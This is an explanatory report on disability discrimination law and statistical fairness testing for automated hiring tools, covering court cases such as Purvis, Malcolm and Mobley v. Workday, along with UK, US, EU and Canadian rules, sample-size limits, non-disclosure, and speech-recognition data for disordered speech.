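Australia's highest court had already taken this approach in the case of Daniel Hoggan, a school pupil who had brain damage from an illness in infancy. The court's summary, *Alexander Purvis on behalf of Daniel Hoggan v The State* (2003), records that his high school suspended him five times in 1997 and finally expelled him for repeated kicking, punching and swearing. A human rights commissioner found discrimination and awarded A$49,000. Daniel's foster father, Alexander Purvis, argued that the violence was part of the disability, so Daniel should be compared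 with a pupil who didn't misbehave.

In *Purvis v New South Wales (Department of Education and Training)* (2003), a majority of the High Court of Australia rejected the argument. The Australian Act required a comparison with someone without the disability in circumstances that were the same or not materially different. Chief Justice Gleeson took this to mean "a pupil without the disability; not a pupil without the violence", and thought such a pupil would probably have been expelled sooner.

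Three other judges in the majority said a court should start with what actually happened, including the assaults, and then ask how the school would have treated a pupil without the disability. They objected that Purvis started by removing every trace of the disability, which left an imaginary situation very unlike the one the school had faced. They also worried that, on his reading, schools and employers could not insist that everyone obey the criminal law. Purvis's lawyer had conceded that the argument would be the same if Daniel's conduct had been life-threatening.

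Justices McHugh and Kirby dissented. They thought the school had failed to take steps that would have eliminated or substantially reduced the disruptive behaviour. In their view, Parliament should fix the Act if it worked harshly in some cases, and a narrow reading designed for a violent pupil could later defeat claimants whom judges would find more deserving.

They had a point, because the ruling isn't limited to violence. *From Wardley to Purvis* criticises it for allowing a school, and by extension an employer, to judge behaviour without considering whether a disability caused it. Carroll & O'Dea Lawyers' *Student's Disability Discrimination Claim Fails* describes a later case in which a pupil named Beau argued that his school should have assessed his behaviour and drawn up a plan for managing it. He too was compared with a pupil without his disabilities in similar circumstances, and he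 lost.

The screen-reader user's case comes out differently depending on which court's comparison the tester borrows.

| Case | Comparator | Treated worse? | Equivalent in the hiring example | Treated worse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark | An employee who could do the job | Yes | An applicant who took 40 minutes | Yes |
| Malcolm | A tenant without the illness who had also sublet | No | A sighted applicant who took 70 minutes | No |
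| Purvis | A pupil without the disability who was equally violent | No | A sighted applicant who took 70 minutes | No |

The approach in Malcolm and Purvis resembles a label-flip test, which changes the disability field and leaves the minutes unchanged. Clark's is closer to counterfactual fairness, though the claimant has less to prove. If the screen reader accounted for only ten of the 30 extra minutes, the applicant would have missed the cut-off anyway, so the decision would pass the counterfactual test. Under Clark, the employer would probably still have to justify the time penalty, because the slowness was partly related to the disability.

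Purvis is a hard case mainly because other children were getting hurt. That is a good reason for a school to act, but it would be equally good at the justification stage. The Australian Act made it difficult to raise there, because a school could plead unjustifiable hardship when deciding whether to admit a pupil, but not when expelling one who had already enrolled. In both Purvis and Malcolm, the statute gave the defendant little room to justify a sensible decision, and the judges protected that decision through their choice of comparator instead. But the same comparator also protects an employer who penalises a slow test-taker, even though slow test-takers don't hurt anyone.

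### Dropping the comparator

The British Parliament responded to Malcolm in section 15 of the *Equality Act 2010*. An employer now discriminates if it treats a disabled person "unfavourably because of something arising in consequence of" the disability, unless it can show that the treatment is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. The word "unfavourably" removes the need to compare the disabled person with someone else, which the 1995 wording, "less favourably than", had required.

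The notes to the *Equality Act 2010* explain that the old law no longer gave the intended protection after Malcolm. In one example, an employee with a visual impairment is dismissed because he can't do as much work as a non-disabled colleague. After Malcolm, the employer could have defended the dismissal by showing that it would also have dismissed a sighted worker who was equally slow. Under the 2010 Act, the employer has to justify the dismissal.

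The screen-reader user has to show that the disability led to the slow time and that the slow time led to the rejection, but doesn't need a comparison with a hypothetical sighted applicant. The employer can then argue that finding knowledgeable staff is a legitimate aim. It clearly is, but taking off points for minutes spent on an inaccessible test is a poor way to pursue it.

Section 15 still involves some comparison, because a court has to decide what counts as unfavourable. UKSC Blog's *Williams v Trustees of Swansea University Pension and Assurance Scheme & Anor* (2018) describes a man who retired early through ill health and challenged his pension scheme for basing an extra payment on his part-time salary. He had been working part-time because of his disability. The Supreme Court held that using the part-time salary was not unfavourable treatment, though it accepted that the threshold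 is relatively low. Being rejected for a job would easily meet it.

Section 15's knowledge requirement is a bigger problem for automated hiring. The section does not apply if the employer didn't know about the disability and could not reasonably have been expected to know. In another of the official examples, a pub licensee refuses to serve a man with cerebral palsy because his slurred speech makes him seem drunk. The licensee is liable if a reasonable person would have realised that the cause was a disability. A human interviewer might notice something similar, but an employer using a scoring system that receives only answers and minutes taken has very little to notice. Leaving the disability field out of the system is supposed to protect applicants, but it can give the employer a defence.

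The ban on indirect discrimination partly fills this gap. It covers rules that apply to everyone but put people with a particular disability at a disadvantage, even if the employer doesn't know that a given applicant is disabled. Parliament extended it to disability in 2010, after the Malcolm judgment. Binns and Kirkham point out that claimants can use statistics to prove the disadvantage but don't have to, and that they needn't explain why the rule causes it. This helps people challenge software whose workings they can't see. The employer can still defend the rule as proportionate.

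### What an employer has to change

Unlike these claims, the duty to make reasonable adjustments requires an employer to do something for a disabled applicant before making its decision. In Britain it applies when an employer's way of doing things, its premises or the lack of some aid puts a disabled person at a substantial disadvantage compared with people who aren't disabled. If a reasonable step would avoid the disadvantage, failing to take it is discrimination in itself. The employer can't pass the cost on to the applicant.

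Suppose the employer gives all 1,000 applicants the same test and scores them by the same formula. The screen-reader user still needs six more correct answers for an interview than someone who finishes in 40 minutes. The employer can't defend this by saying that everyone took the same test, because the applicant is objecting to being treated the same. A club that makes every man wear a collar and tie may also have to waive the rule for a member whose psoriasis makes wearing them painful.

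The adjustment also has to work. With the accessible version, which takes 50 minutes, a screen-reader user with 45 correct answers gets an interview, but one with 43 does not. If the employer instead keeps the old test and starts the time penalty at 70 minutes, both get interviews, though they have to spend over an hour on a badly built test. An employer whose only adjustment was the accessible version might not have done enough.

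In recruitment, an employer generally owes the duty only to applicants it knows, or should know, are disabled and likely to be at a disadvantage. Applicants often have to ask for different treatment, which means disclosing their disability. In the experiment by Ameri and colleagues, employers responded less often to applicants who disclosed.

British law also lets an employer go further than the duty requires, because treating a disabled person more favourably than a non-disabled person is not discrimination. An employer could add six points to the screen-reader user's score, or guarantee interviews to disabled applicants who meet the minimum standard, and a non-disabled applicant who lost out would have no claim for disability discrimination. Adding points by race or sex would normally be unlawful. Binns and Kirkham note that positive action for other groups must not become positive discrimination.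 A two-sided fairness test, like the one DWP applied to its fraud model, can therefore flag a gap in favour of disabled people that an employer created lawfully and on purpose.

Put together, the screen-reader user has four possible claims in Britain, and they differ in what the applicant has to compare.

| Claim | Comparison | Likely result for the unchanged test |
|---|---|---|
| Direct discrimination | A person without the disability but with similar abilities | Fails, because the formula ignores disability |
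| Discrimination arising from disability | None | Succeeds, unless the employer justifies the penalty or couldn't have known |
| Indirect discrimination | People with the same disability against everyone else | Succeeds, unless the employer justifies the penalty |
| Failure to make adjustments | The applicant against people who aren't disabled | Succeeds if the employer knew, or should have known, and a reasonable change would have helped |

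The test for direct discrimination is still useful in some cases. If an employer refuses to shortlist a blind woman for a computer job because it wrongly assumes that blind people can't use computers, the comparator is a sighted person who is equally good with computers. Holding ability fixed makes sense here because the employer never measured hers.

### The American screen-out rule

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) also requires reasonable accommodation unless it would cause the employer undue hardship. It separately bans tests and other selection criteria that "screen out or tend to screen out" disabled people, unless the employer shows that they are job-related and consistent with business necessity. The ban protects "an individual with a disability" as well as a class of such individuals, so the screen-reader user may not need figures for the other four applicants who use assistive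 technology. This matters because, in a group of five, one lucky result would shift the selection rate by 20 percentage points.

A neighbouring provision fits the hiring example almost exactly. When an applicant has an impairment of sensory, manual or speaking skills, the employer must choose and run its tests so that the results reflect what the test is meant to measure and not the impairment. The exception is a test meant to measure the impaired skill itself. An employer testing job knowledge can't use that exception to take points off for using a screen reader.

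If the employer counts minutes because the job is urgent, it has to show that speed is necessary and that the applicant could not work fast enough even with reasonable accommodation (the first and third of the four questions). Under the ADA, the employer bears the burden of showing that a screening test is job-related and necessary, which is sensible because applicants rarely know what a test is for.

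Federal policy has since turned against rules of this general type. "Disparate impact" liability is based on a practice's unequal effects and requires no proof of intent. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to give low priority to enforcing all statutes and regulations to the extent that they include it. The provisions cited in that instruction cover characteristics such as race, sex and national origin, not disability. But "all statutes" is broad enough to include the ADA, under which the Supreme Court has recognised disparate-impact claims.

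So the order probably affects disability law, but only by changing which cases federal agencies choose to pursue. A president cannot repeal the screen-out rule, because Congress wrote it into the Act, and applicants can still sue under it. Accommodation is a separate duty that doesn't depend on disparate impact. In practice, applicants lose the agencies' help, which matters most to those who can't afford a lawyer or can't find out how a test works.

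### Gaps in employment: *Mobley v. Workday*

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, brought the best-known lawsuit over AI hiring against the software company Workday in 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used its platform and was rejected every time, often within minutes. Three other people have joined the proposed class action. One of them, Jill Hughes, claims under the ADA that Workday's tools screen applicants by proxies for their health, according to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026).

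On 22 June 2026 Judge Rita Lin refused to dismiss the claim about proxies, which include gaps in employment history. Sellers (2026) reported in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* that Lin also rejected Workday's argument that California's discrimination law can't apply when both the applicant and the job are outside the state. Workday allegedly directed the screening from its California headquarters. Lin dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds.

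At this stage a judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and asks whether they could support a claim, so the ruling does not establish that Workday's software penalises gaps or that it does so unlawfully. The stakes are still large because, according to court filings cited by Sellers, employers using Workday's tools rejected about 1.1 billion applications in the period covered by the case.

Workday replied that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits like race, age, or disability". This is fairness through unawareness, and it doesn't answer the allegation, because employment dates can act as a proxy for disability. Workday also assumes that an unbroken work history is a job qualification, which is the question at issue.

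An employment gap can disadvantage disabled applicants as a proxy or as a mediator. It is a proxy if a hiring system marks applicants down for gaps because gaps help identify people who are likely to be ill or disabled. The system is then effectively selecting on disability, which would be unfair even if it saved employers money. The gap is a mediator if the system marks down every gap for its own sake and disabled people have more of them. An employer might then have a defence if it could show that long gaps predict worse work in that job and that no fairer measure would do.

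To tell the two apart, the plaintiffs would need to see how the software treats gaps, for example by comparing its scores for otherwise identical applications with and without one. They could then check whether the size of the drop matches any difference in job performance. An employer generally can't ask applicants before an offer whether a gap was due to illness, so it can't excuse only those gaps. The simplest remedy is to ignore gaps for everyone and test current skills if those are the concern.

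### Reading faces: the complaint against Criteria

The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties organisation, and its Northern California affiliate filed a complaint on 6 October asking California's Civil Rights Department to investigate Criteria Corporation, which sells hiring assessments. The complaint mainly concerns a test called Emotify, which is supposed to show applicants' emotional intelligence. The applicants themselves, rather than software, match facial expressions to descriptions of emotions.

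They argue that the test closely resembles the ones clinicians use to diagnose autism, and that it may screen out qualified autistic applicants. Under a comparison like the one in Purvis, these applicants would have little to complain about, because a non-autistic applicant who matched just as few faces correctly would get the same score. Under the screen-out rule, the outcome depends instead on whether the employer can show that the skill is necessary for the job.

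Some jobs could require reading other people's emotions. A counsellor who regularly misses signs of distress might do the work badly, but it is much harder to see why an accountant would need to label photographs of faces. Even for the counsellor, the employer should check that the score predicts how well autistic people handle real conversations, where they can also use words and context and ask what someone is feeling. A practice conversation might measure the skill better. The ACLU's announcement gives no scores for autistic applicants, so how many of them the test excludes is still unknown.

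The complaint's second legal argument doesn't depend on anyone's score. Both California law and the ADA forbid employers to make disability-related inquiries or require medical examinations before a conditional job offer. At that stage they may ask only about an applicant's ability to do the job. The ACLU argues that a test so similar to a diagnostic one probably counts as a disability-related inquiry or a medical or psychological examination. If that is right, using it before an offer would be unlawful even if autistic applicants did as well as everyone else, and comparing their results could not have revealed the problem.

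## Can a disparity be detected when disability is varied and often undisclosed?

An employer would struggle to find out whether Emotify screens out autistic applicants, because it would have few of them and many wouldn't have disclosed that they're autistic. A tester can rarely detect even a large gap in hiring at a single employer, but the barrier that causes the gap is often much easier to find.

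### How many people does a test need?

A fair lottery for the 20 interviews in the hiring example would leave out all 50 disabled applicants about 35% of the time. For the five who use assistive technology, the chance is

C(995, 20) ÷ C(1000, 20) ≈ 0.90

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. So an employer could bar all five, and nine times out of ten a fair lottery would have left them out too. More job postings help, but slowly. If the employer ran identical postings and never interviewed a disabled applicant, chance would become an unlikely explanation after three of them (about 4%). For the assistive-technology users, it would take 30.

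Most discrimination is less absolute than a ban, which makes it harder to detect. In the American experiment with accounting jobs, disclosing a disability cut employers' interest by 26%. If 10% of other applicants get a callback, a drop of that size leaves disabled applicants with 7.4%. Researchers usually want a test that raises a false alarm no more than 5% of the time when there is no gap, and that catches a real gap 80% of the time (its "power"). The number of people they need in each group is roughly

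n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.1 × 0.9 + 0.074 × 0.926] ÷ (0.1 − 0.074)² ≈ 1,840

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and the 0.84 to the 80% power. The experimenters could reach this number because they wrote the applications themselves, about 2,000 of each kind, whereas an employer has only the applications it receives.

| Callback rates to tell apart | Smaller group's share of applicants | People needed in that group | Applicants needed in total |
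|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 7.4% | 50% | 1,840 | 3,680 |
| 10% and 7.4% | 5% (all disabled applicants) | 850 | 17,000 |
| 10% and 7.4% | 0.5% (assistive-technology users) | 800 | 160,000 |
| 2% and 1.48% | 5% (all disabled applicants) | 4,500 | 91,000 |

The last row uses the 2% interview rate from the hiring example. Even a very large employer would need years to collect that many applications, and by then it would probably have changed the test.

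With samples this small, an employer can learn almost nothing from a finding of "no significant difference". If none of five screen-reader users gets an interview, the data are compatible with any true selection rate from zero to about 45%. Publishing that range would at least show readers how uncertain the estimate is.

### One category, many disabilities

Combining all disabled people into one group makes the sample larger, but it can hide the people who are worst off. Suppose an employer calls back 10% of its non-disabled applicants. It also has 1,000 disabled applicants, 100 of whom use screen readers. It calls back one of the screen-reader users (1%) and 99 of the other 900 (11%). The overall callback rate for disabled applicants is also 10%, so the discrimination ratio is 1, which indicates no disparity.

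Trewin warns about this and also rejects testing every subgroup as a solution. Ten yes-or-no facts about a person, such as whether they use a screen reader or have a tremor, produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, which is more than the employer's 1,000 applicants.

Testing many subgroups also produces false alarms. If an employer treats everyone fairly and runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level, it has a 64% chance of finding at least one statistically significant gap. The standard correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which raises the sample needed for each comparison from 1,840 people per group to about 3,500.

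Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, offer a cleverer way to search. They point out that a system can treat men and women equally, and Black and white people equally, while favouring only Black men and white women. Their method requires that, for every subgroup in a large, specified collection,

subgroup's share of the population × gap between its rate and the overall rate ≤ γ

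where γ is a small tolerance. An auditing algorithm looks for the subgroup that breaks this rule most badly, a learning algorithm adjusts the model in response, and the two repeat the process. Nobody has to list the subgroups one at a time. The data they need depend on how complicated the subgroup definitions can be, and grow much more slowly than the number of subgroups. In the worst case the search is computationally intractable, so in practice they use heuristics that can miss a violation.

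For disability, this method could find a combination nobody had thought to check, such as screen-reader users who also type slowly. But it can only search recorded facts, and it gives small groups very little weight. If assistive-technology users are 0.5% of applicants, and a system rejects all of them but calls back 10% of everyone else, the disparity scores about 0.005 × 0.1 = 0.0005. A gap of a tenth of a percentage point affecting half of all applicants gets the same score. The method weights groups by size because no one can reliably estimate rates for tiny groups, but this means it can approve a system that excludes every member of one.

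### How non-disclosure changes the measured gap

Many disabled people don't disclose their disabilities because disclosure has harmed them or others. Trewin describes a 2018 case in which the American testing organisation ACT was passing information about applicants' disabilities to colleges and selling it to third parties, and students sued.

When disabled applicants don't disclose, the employer counts them as non-disabled. If disclosure is random, this barely affects the ratio of callback rates. Suppose 100,000 people apply, 5,000 of them disabled, and the true callback rates are 7.4% for disabled applicants and 10% for the rest, a ratio of 0.74. If only 2,000 disabled applicants disclose, the employer compares them with the other 98,000, whose callback rate is about 9.9%, and measures a ratio of about 0.75.

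| What happens | Callback rate, disclosed | Callback rate, undisclosed | Measured ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure makes no difference | 7.4% | 7.4% | 0.75 |
| Disclosure puts recruiters off | 5% | 9% | 0.50 |
| Disclosure gets people an accessible test | 10% | 5.7% | 1.01 |

In every row, the 5,000 disabled applicants get a total of 370 callbacks. The measured gap is much too large in the second row and disappears in the third, where all the harm falls on applicants who did not disclose their disability. An employer that makes accommodation easy to request, but provides it only on request, could get the third row's result and take it as proof that its hiring is fair.

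Wrongly recording non-disabled people as disabled distorts the ratio more than missing disabled people at random, because the disabled group is much smaller. Trewin notes that impairments vary in intensity and often change over time, while a database entry stays the same until somebody updates it. Suppose every disabled applicant is now recorded correctly, but 2% of the 95,000 non-disabled applicants are also listed as disabled in old records, perhaps because they have recovered. Those 1,900 people raise the "disabled" callback rate to 8.1%, so the ratio becomes 0.81 and the employer passes the four-fifths rule.

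When a condition comes and goes, a truthful answer about disability can be out of date by the time of the test. Someone with multiple sclerosis might answer "no" when registering with a recruiter and then take the timed test during a relapse. Their slow time goes into the non-disabled group's results, which makes the gap look smaller. Asking again on the day of the test would help but would mean collecting more medical information.

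Even when people answer honestly, the number counted as disabled depends on how the question defines disability. Trewin cites a US Census Bureau estimate that one in five people had a disability in 2010. The Bureau's American Community Survey, which asks six short questions about difficulties such as hearing and walking, counted about 12% that year. The Accessible Canada Act includes temporary and episodic impairments, whereas British law generally requires an effect that lasts, or is likely to last, at least 12 months.

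A broad disability question usually adds people who face fewer barriers to the disabled group. If it added 5,000 applicants with the ordinary callback rate of 10%, the group's average would rise to 8.7% and its ratio would rise from 0.74 to 0.87, with no change in how the employer treated anyone. A very narrow question puts people who face real barriers into the comparison group. Testers therefore need to publish the wording of their question with the result, and ideally ask about particular barriers as well as diagnoses.

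### What may an employer record?

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the ADA in employment, recognises an exception to the American ban on asking applicants about disability. Employers may invite applicants to identify themselves as disabled for affirmative action, if answering is voluntary and they keep the answers confidential and separate from the applications. Regulations from 2013 required many federal contractors to do this, although in 2025 the Labor Department proposed dropping the requirement. American employers can therefore lawfully collect some data, but only from applicants who choose to disclose.

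New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year. The auditor compares results by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law does not require any comparison by disability, so a tool could reject every screen-reader user and still pass the audit. Adding disability to the list might not help those users, because the city's rules let auditors leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data.

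In Europe, the main limits come from data-protection law. Information about someone's disability usually counts as health data (European Disability Forum [EDF], 2026). Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits organisations from processing health data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Consent is a weak basis in hiring because an applicant may not feel free to refuse a prospective employer. Article 22 restricts decisions that software makes alone and that seriously affect people, and restricts them further if they use sensitive data.

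The EU is revising the GDPR. Member states agreed their position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The next day, Lexie White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council was heading into negotiations on the final text, so the changes were not yet law.

The EU has already changed the AI Act, however. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added an Article 4a on using sensitive data to detect and correct bias, and IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI* gives 27 July 2026 as the date the amendments entered into force. The original Act gave this permission only to providers (roughly, developers) of high-risk systems, a category that includes recruitment software. Article 4a extends it to organisations that use those systems, and to providers and users of other AI. The processing must be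 strictly necessary, and the organisation must meet six conditions:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work.
2. Technical measures limit re-use and protect privacy, for example by replacing names with codes.
3. Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
4. No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
5. The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
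6. Its records explain why it needed sensitive data.

The fourth and fifth conditions protect applicants but make the sampling problem worse. The fourth seems to prevent an employer with five applicants who use screen readers from enlarging the sample by combining its data with that of 200 other employers. The fifth makes it harder to collect data over many years of postings. An employer could still publish totals, but a total for five people might identify them.

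Article 4a also doesn't require most organisations to test anything. The AI Act does require providers of high-risk systems to test, but for recruitment software that duty won't apply until 2 December 2027.

In a June 2026 briefing, written before the final adoption, EDF objects that the permission to use sensitive data is much broader than the duty to test for bias. Organisations can use the data without asking the people concerned, and largely decide for themselves when they need it and how much. EDF also fears that companies will treat recordings of sign language or unusual speech as free raw material for their products.

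The EU defends Article 4a on the grounds that finding bias protects people from discrimination. This argument has some statistical support, because if people could refuse to have their data used, those who agreed might be unrepresentative in the same way as the 2,000 applicants who disclosed. But Article 4a doesn't remove that bias, since an employer can't analyse answers that applicants never gave. People are more likely to answer honestly if they trust the organisation asking, and denying them a say in how it uses their answers seems unlikely to build that trust.

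### Testing a model is different from deciding about a person

An employer can use the same disability field to test a model or as an input that helps determine what happens to a particular applicant. In a test, an analyst links the field to results after the decisions are made, looks for a gap, and changes the system for everybody if there is one. The recruiter never needs to see the field for this.

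Some remedies in the hiring example need only the first use. If an analyst finds that the time penalty excludes screen-reader users, the employer can drop the penalty for all 1,000 applicants. Other remedies need the second use. A model could score slow screen-reader users at 80% instead of 42% only if its inputs identified them, and a rule that subtracts their extra minutes would need the same information.

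Article 4a covers bias detection and correction, and its requirement to delete the data is hard to reconcile with a model that needs each new applicant's disability status. An employer running such a model would probably need another legal basis. Binns and Kirkham point out that British law can conflict on this point, because equality law in practice requires automated decisions to take account of who is disabled, while data-protection law limits when they may do so. One way to avoid the problem is to ask applicants what they need instead of what condition they have. An applicant who answers "I use a screen reader" still reveals a good deal, but the answer is enough to arrange an accessible test, and a different person can score it.

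### When harm is "statistically insignificant"

Jutta Treviranus, who directs Canada's Inclusive Design Research Centre, argues that ordinary standards of evidence fail disabled people. In testimony to a parliamentary committee, published by openparliament.ca, she said that disabled people differ from each other more than people near the average do. Because there are no large, uniform groups of them to study, she said, "there is no statistical significance". She argues that governments that act only on statistically significant evidence will therefore ignore them. She sees the same obstacle in research funding, where disability projects struggle to show significance or find enough peers to review them.

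Her claim is too strong if it means that nobody can ever get a significant result, since the accounting experiment found a clear gap for two specific disabilities. But that experiment used thousands of invented applicants, which isn't possible when studying how a real test treats real screen-reader users. She is right about the mistake in reasoning. A study with a 10% chance of detecting a harm will usually miss it, so its failure to find one is hardly a reason to do nothing.

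Treviranus also chaired the committee behind Accessibility Standards Canada's *Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), a national standard known as CAN-ASC-6.2. It requires organisations to report their systems' performance separately for disabled people. But where there is a threat of serious or irreversible harm, it rules out "lack of quantifiable certainty" as a reason for postponing effective measures to prevent that harm. The wording closely follows the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment.

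The standard also requires organisations to:

- keep a public registry of harms, contested decisions and reported barriers, including those from low-impact decisions, which can add up;
- set limits on acceptable risk together with national disability organisations;
- get disabled people's informed consent before subjecting them to AI-assisted decisions, and give them access to an equivalent alternative.

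A registry of complaints can reveal a problem that no single employer would notice. If five employers each hear from one blind applicant whose screen reader froze on the same question, the five complaints together are strong evidence of a fault in the test. They don't show how common the problem is, because the registry doesn't count applicants who had no trouble. It will also miss applicants who never learn why they were rejected.

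Privacy is also a difficulty. Accessibility Standards Canada notes that data about disabled people are so distinctive that they easily identify someone, yet it requires anonymisation strong enough to make identification impossible. That requirement is hard to meet for a registry entry about a deafblind accountant in a small town. The organisation might have to publish the barrier and leave out nearly everything about the person.

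The right to an alternative avoids some of these problems. Organisations must offer it to everyone a decision affects, so nobody needs to disclose a disability to use it. People can choose a process without AI or one in which a human directly checks the decision, though the human may be no fairer. OCAD University's *Trust Meter Technical Specification* (2026), non-binding guidance written to support the standard, recommends weighing the risk of discrimination by an AI system against the risk from human decision-makers, who may also be biased against unusual cases.

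The standard is voluntary, and the agency that publishes it can't enforce it. It doesn't define "serious" harm. One lost interview may not qualify, but a series of them across a working life could, and the standard specifically calls for organisations to consider harms that accumulate. Someone still has to judge when a few reports justify changing a system, though they can't use a p-value to decide.

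### Testing with a varied group of disabled users

The test suites that Trewin suggests avoid much of the sampling problem. For the hiring test, an employer could pay people who use screen readers, magnifiers, voice control and switches to take it before any applicant does, then check whether people with equal knowledge get equal scores.

One case can be enough to prove a fault. Once two testers with equal knowledge score 45 and 39 because one used a screen reader, the employer doesn't need 1,840 more people to confirm that the rule penalises people for taking longer. It also doesn't need to ask applicants anything, because the testers have agreed to take part as disabled people.

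Detecting a delay in completion times also takes far fewer people than detecting a difference in interview rates. Suppose completion times typically vary by 15 minutes from person to person (the standard deviation). The average for five screen-reader users would then vary by about 15 ÷ √5 = 6.7 minutes, so a 30-minute delay would be more than four times what chance typically produces. Five people would therefore be enough to show quite convincingly that the employer's test is slow for them to use, even though they are too few to show anything about its interview rates.

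How well a suite works depends on who is in it. If a fault affects one in 20 disabled users, a random group of 30 testers has a 21% chance of missing it. Getting that risk below 5% takes 59 testers, or 299 if the fault affects one in 100. Deliberately recruiting a varied group, including people with several impairments and people whose condition fluctuates, is better than aiming for a representative sample. The Canadian standard requires organisations to involve disabled people or their organisations in accessibility testing before using an AI system, and to pay them fairly.

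Artificial profiles are cheaper and can cover more combinations, but they include only the difficulties their designers thought of. A designer who has never used a screen reader may add 30 minutes to a simulated applicant's time but overlook an unlabelled button that makes the assessment impossible to finish. A language model may also identify an artificial profile as a test. Its answers can vary between runs, so testers should repeat each case.

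A suite of test cases can't show how many applicants a fault has harmed, or whether a recruiter throws away the applications of people who disclose a disability. A company that knows the cases in advance can fix those and nothing else, so an outside tester should keep some of them secret. Trewin wants developers to publish whether disabled people took part in testing, what the tests found and which groups a system is known to serve badly. An employer choosing a hiring test could then see that nobody had tried it with a braille display, and arrange for someone to do so before relying on the scores.

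## Does better representation in the data close the gap?

The scarcity of disabled people in the data makes a disparity hard to detect. It also helps to cause one, because a model fits poorly where it has few examples. Suppose a voice assistant has to learn how long people pause between words, so that it can treat any longer silence as the end of a request. Of its 1,000 training speakers, 995 pause for 0.3 seconds and five, who have a speech impairment, pause for 1.3 seconds. If the model can learn only one number, and training minimizes squared error, it settles on the average:

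(995 × 0.3 + 5 × 1.3) ÷ 1,000 = 0.305 seconds

The assistant will then interrupt the five slower speakers after every word. Rebalancing the data to 500 speakers of each kind raises the assistant's waiting time to 0.8 seconds. It still interrupts the slower speakers, and everyone else has to wait half a second longer.

More data works better if the model can tell the two kinds of speaker apart, for example by how fast they talk. With enough examples, it can then learn a separate pause for each. If pauses in the smaller group vary by 0.5 seconds from person to person, an average from five speakers will typically be off by 0.5 ÷ √5 = 0.22 seconds. With 500 speakers, the error falls to about 0.02 seconds.

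The usual precedent for making data more representative comes from face analysis. In 2018 researchers reported that prominent systems made far more errors on Black women than on white men. IBM responded by balancing its training data, which Trewin says cut the disparity by an order of magnitude. She recommends representative data for disability too, but expects that data to be harder to balance.

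### Speech recognition

Speech recognition provides the best evidence on disability, because a correct transcript shows what the system should have produced. *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025) reports that the largest public English collection suitable for training between 2008 and 2023 held only 22 hours of speech from 16 people. Over that period, the lowest error rates fell by a factor of three for speakers with dysarthria and by a factor of five for other speakers. Whether the gap narrowed depends on how you measure it. If the rates had started at 50% and 5%, they would have ended at about 17% and 1%. The difference would have shrunk from 45 percentage points to 16, but the ratio would have grown from 10 to 17.

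The Speech Accessibility Project, based at the University of Illinois, set out to fix the shortage. Zheng and colleagues ran a competition using about 415 hours of its recordings, from 524 people with Parkinson's disease, amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), cerebral palsy, Down syndrome or a stroke. Teams trained their systems on recordings of 369 of these speakers. The final ranking was based on 50 of the other speakers, using only sentences that did not appear in the training data.

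| Word error rate | Untuned Whisper model | Tuned on the Project's speech |
|---|---|---|
| All test speakers | 17.8% | 8.1% (best team) |
| Parkinson's disease | 17.1% | 10.1% (average of top five) |
| ALS | 16.9% | 7.4% (average of top five) |

The first row may overstate the effect of the data, because the winners started from a different model, Nvidia's Parakeet. The third-placed team started from the same version of Whisper as the baseline and reached 10.5%, a reduction of 41%, though it also used other techniques, such as removing transcribed text that nobody had said. Data alone clearly wasn't enough, since ten of the 22 teams failed to beat the untuned model despite having the same recordings.

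The competition also had no speakers without disabilities, so its results can't show how much of the gap remains. And individual error rates varied a lot around the averages. With the winning system, speakers with Parkinson's had an average error rate of 9.6% and a standard deviation of 14 points, so some of them must still have had very high error rates.

A second competition produced similar gains. *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech* (Nguyen, Dinh and Phan, 2026) reports a character error rate of 7.81%, compared with 15.26% for the official baseline. Among new speakers, tuning helped most where an off-the-shelf recognizer had done worst. This is encouraging, because extra data could easily have helped only people whose speech the software already transcribed almost correctly.

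Nguyen and colleagues also found an error rate of 2.58% on sentences the system had seen in training and 6.42% on new ones. That difference was larger than the one between familiar and unfamiliar speakers. A developer that tests its system on the same scripts it recorded for training could therefore report less than half the error rate that people get when they say something new.

In *Towards a Single ASR Model That Generalizes to Disordered Speech*, Tobin, Tomanek and Venugopalan (2024), working at Google, tuned a speech recognizer with about 1,000 hours of disordered speech, less than 1% of its training data. Recognition of disordered speech improved by 33% when people read prompts and by 26% in spontaneous conversation. The tuning closed 64% of the gap between the general system and models personalized for individual speakers. They found no significant loss of accuracy for everyone else,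 which Trewin had raised in 2018 as a risk of including unusual speech.

Including standard speech in the training data helps too. *Speech Recognition With LLMs Adapted to Disordered Speech Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a model trained on 30% disordered and 70% standard speech did significantly better on disordered speech, with little loss on standard speech. Models trained on only one kind of speech generalized extremely poorly.

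These results may not carry over to people who are deaf or who stutter. The Project's five conditions don't include deafness or stuttering, although seven speakers in the competition data produced extremely long runs of stuttering. In Harvard Gazette's *Why AI fairness conversations must include disabled people*, Lawrence Weru, a Harvard researcher with a stutter, describes stuttering while asking Siri for directions and not being understood.

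### Wheelchair users and vehicles

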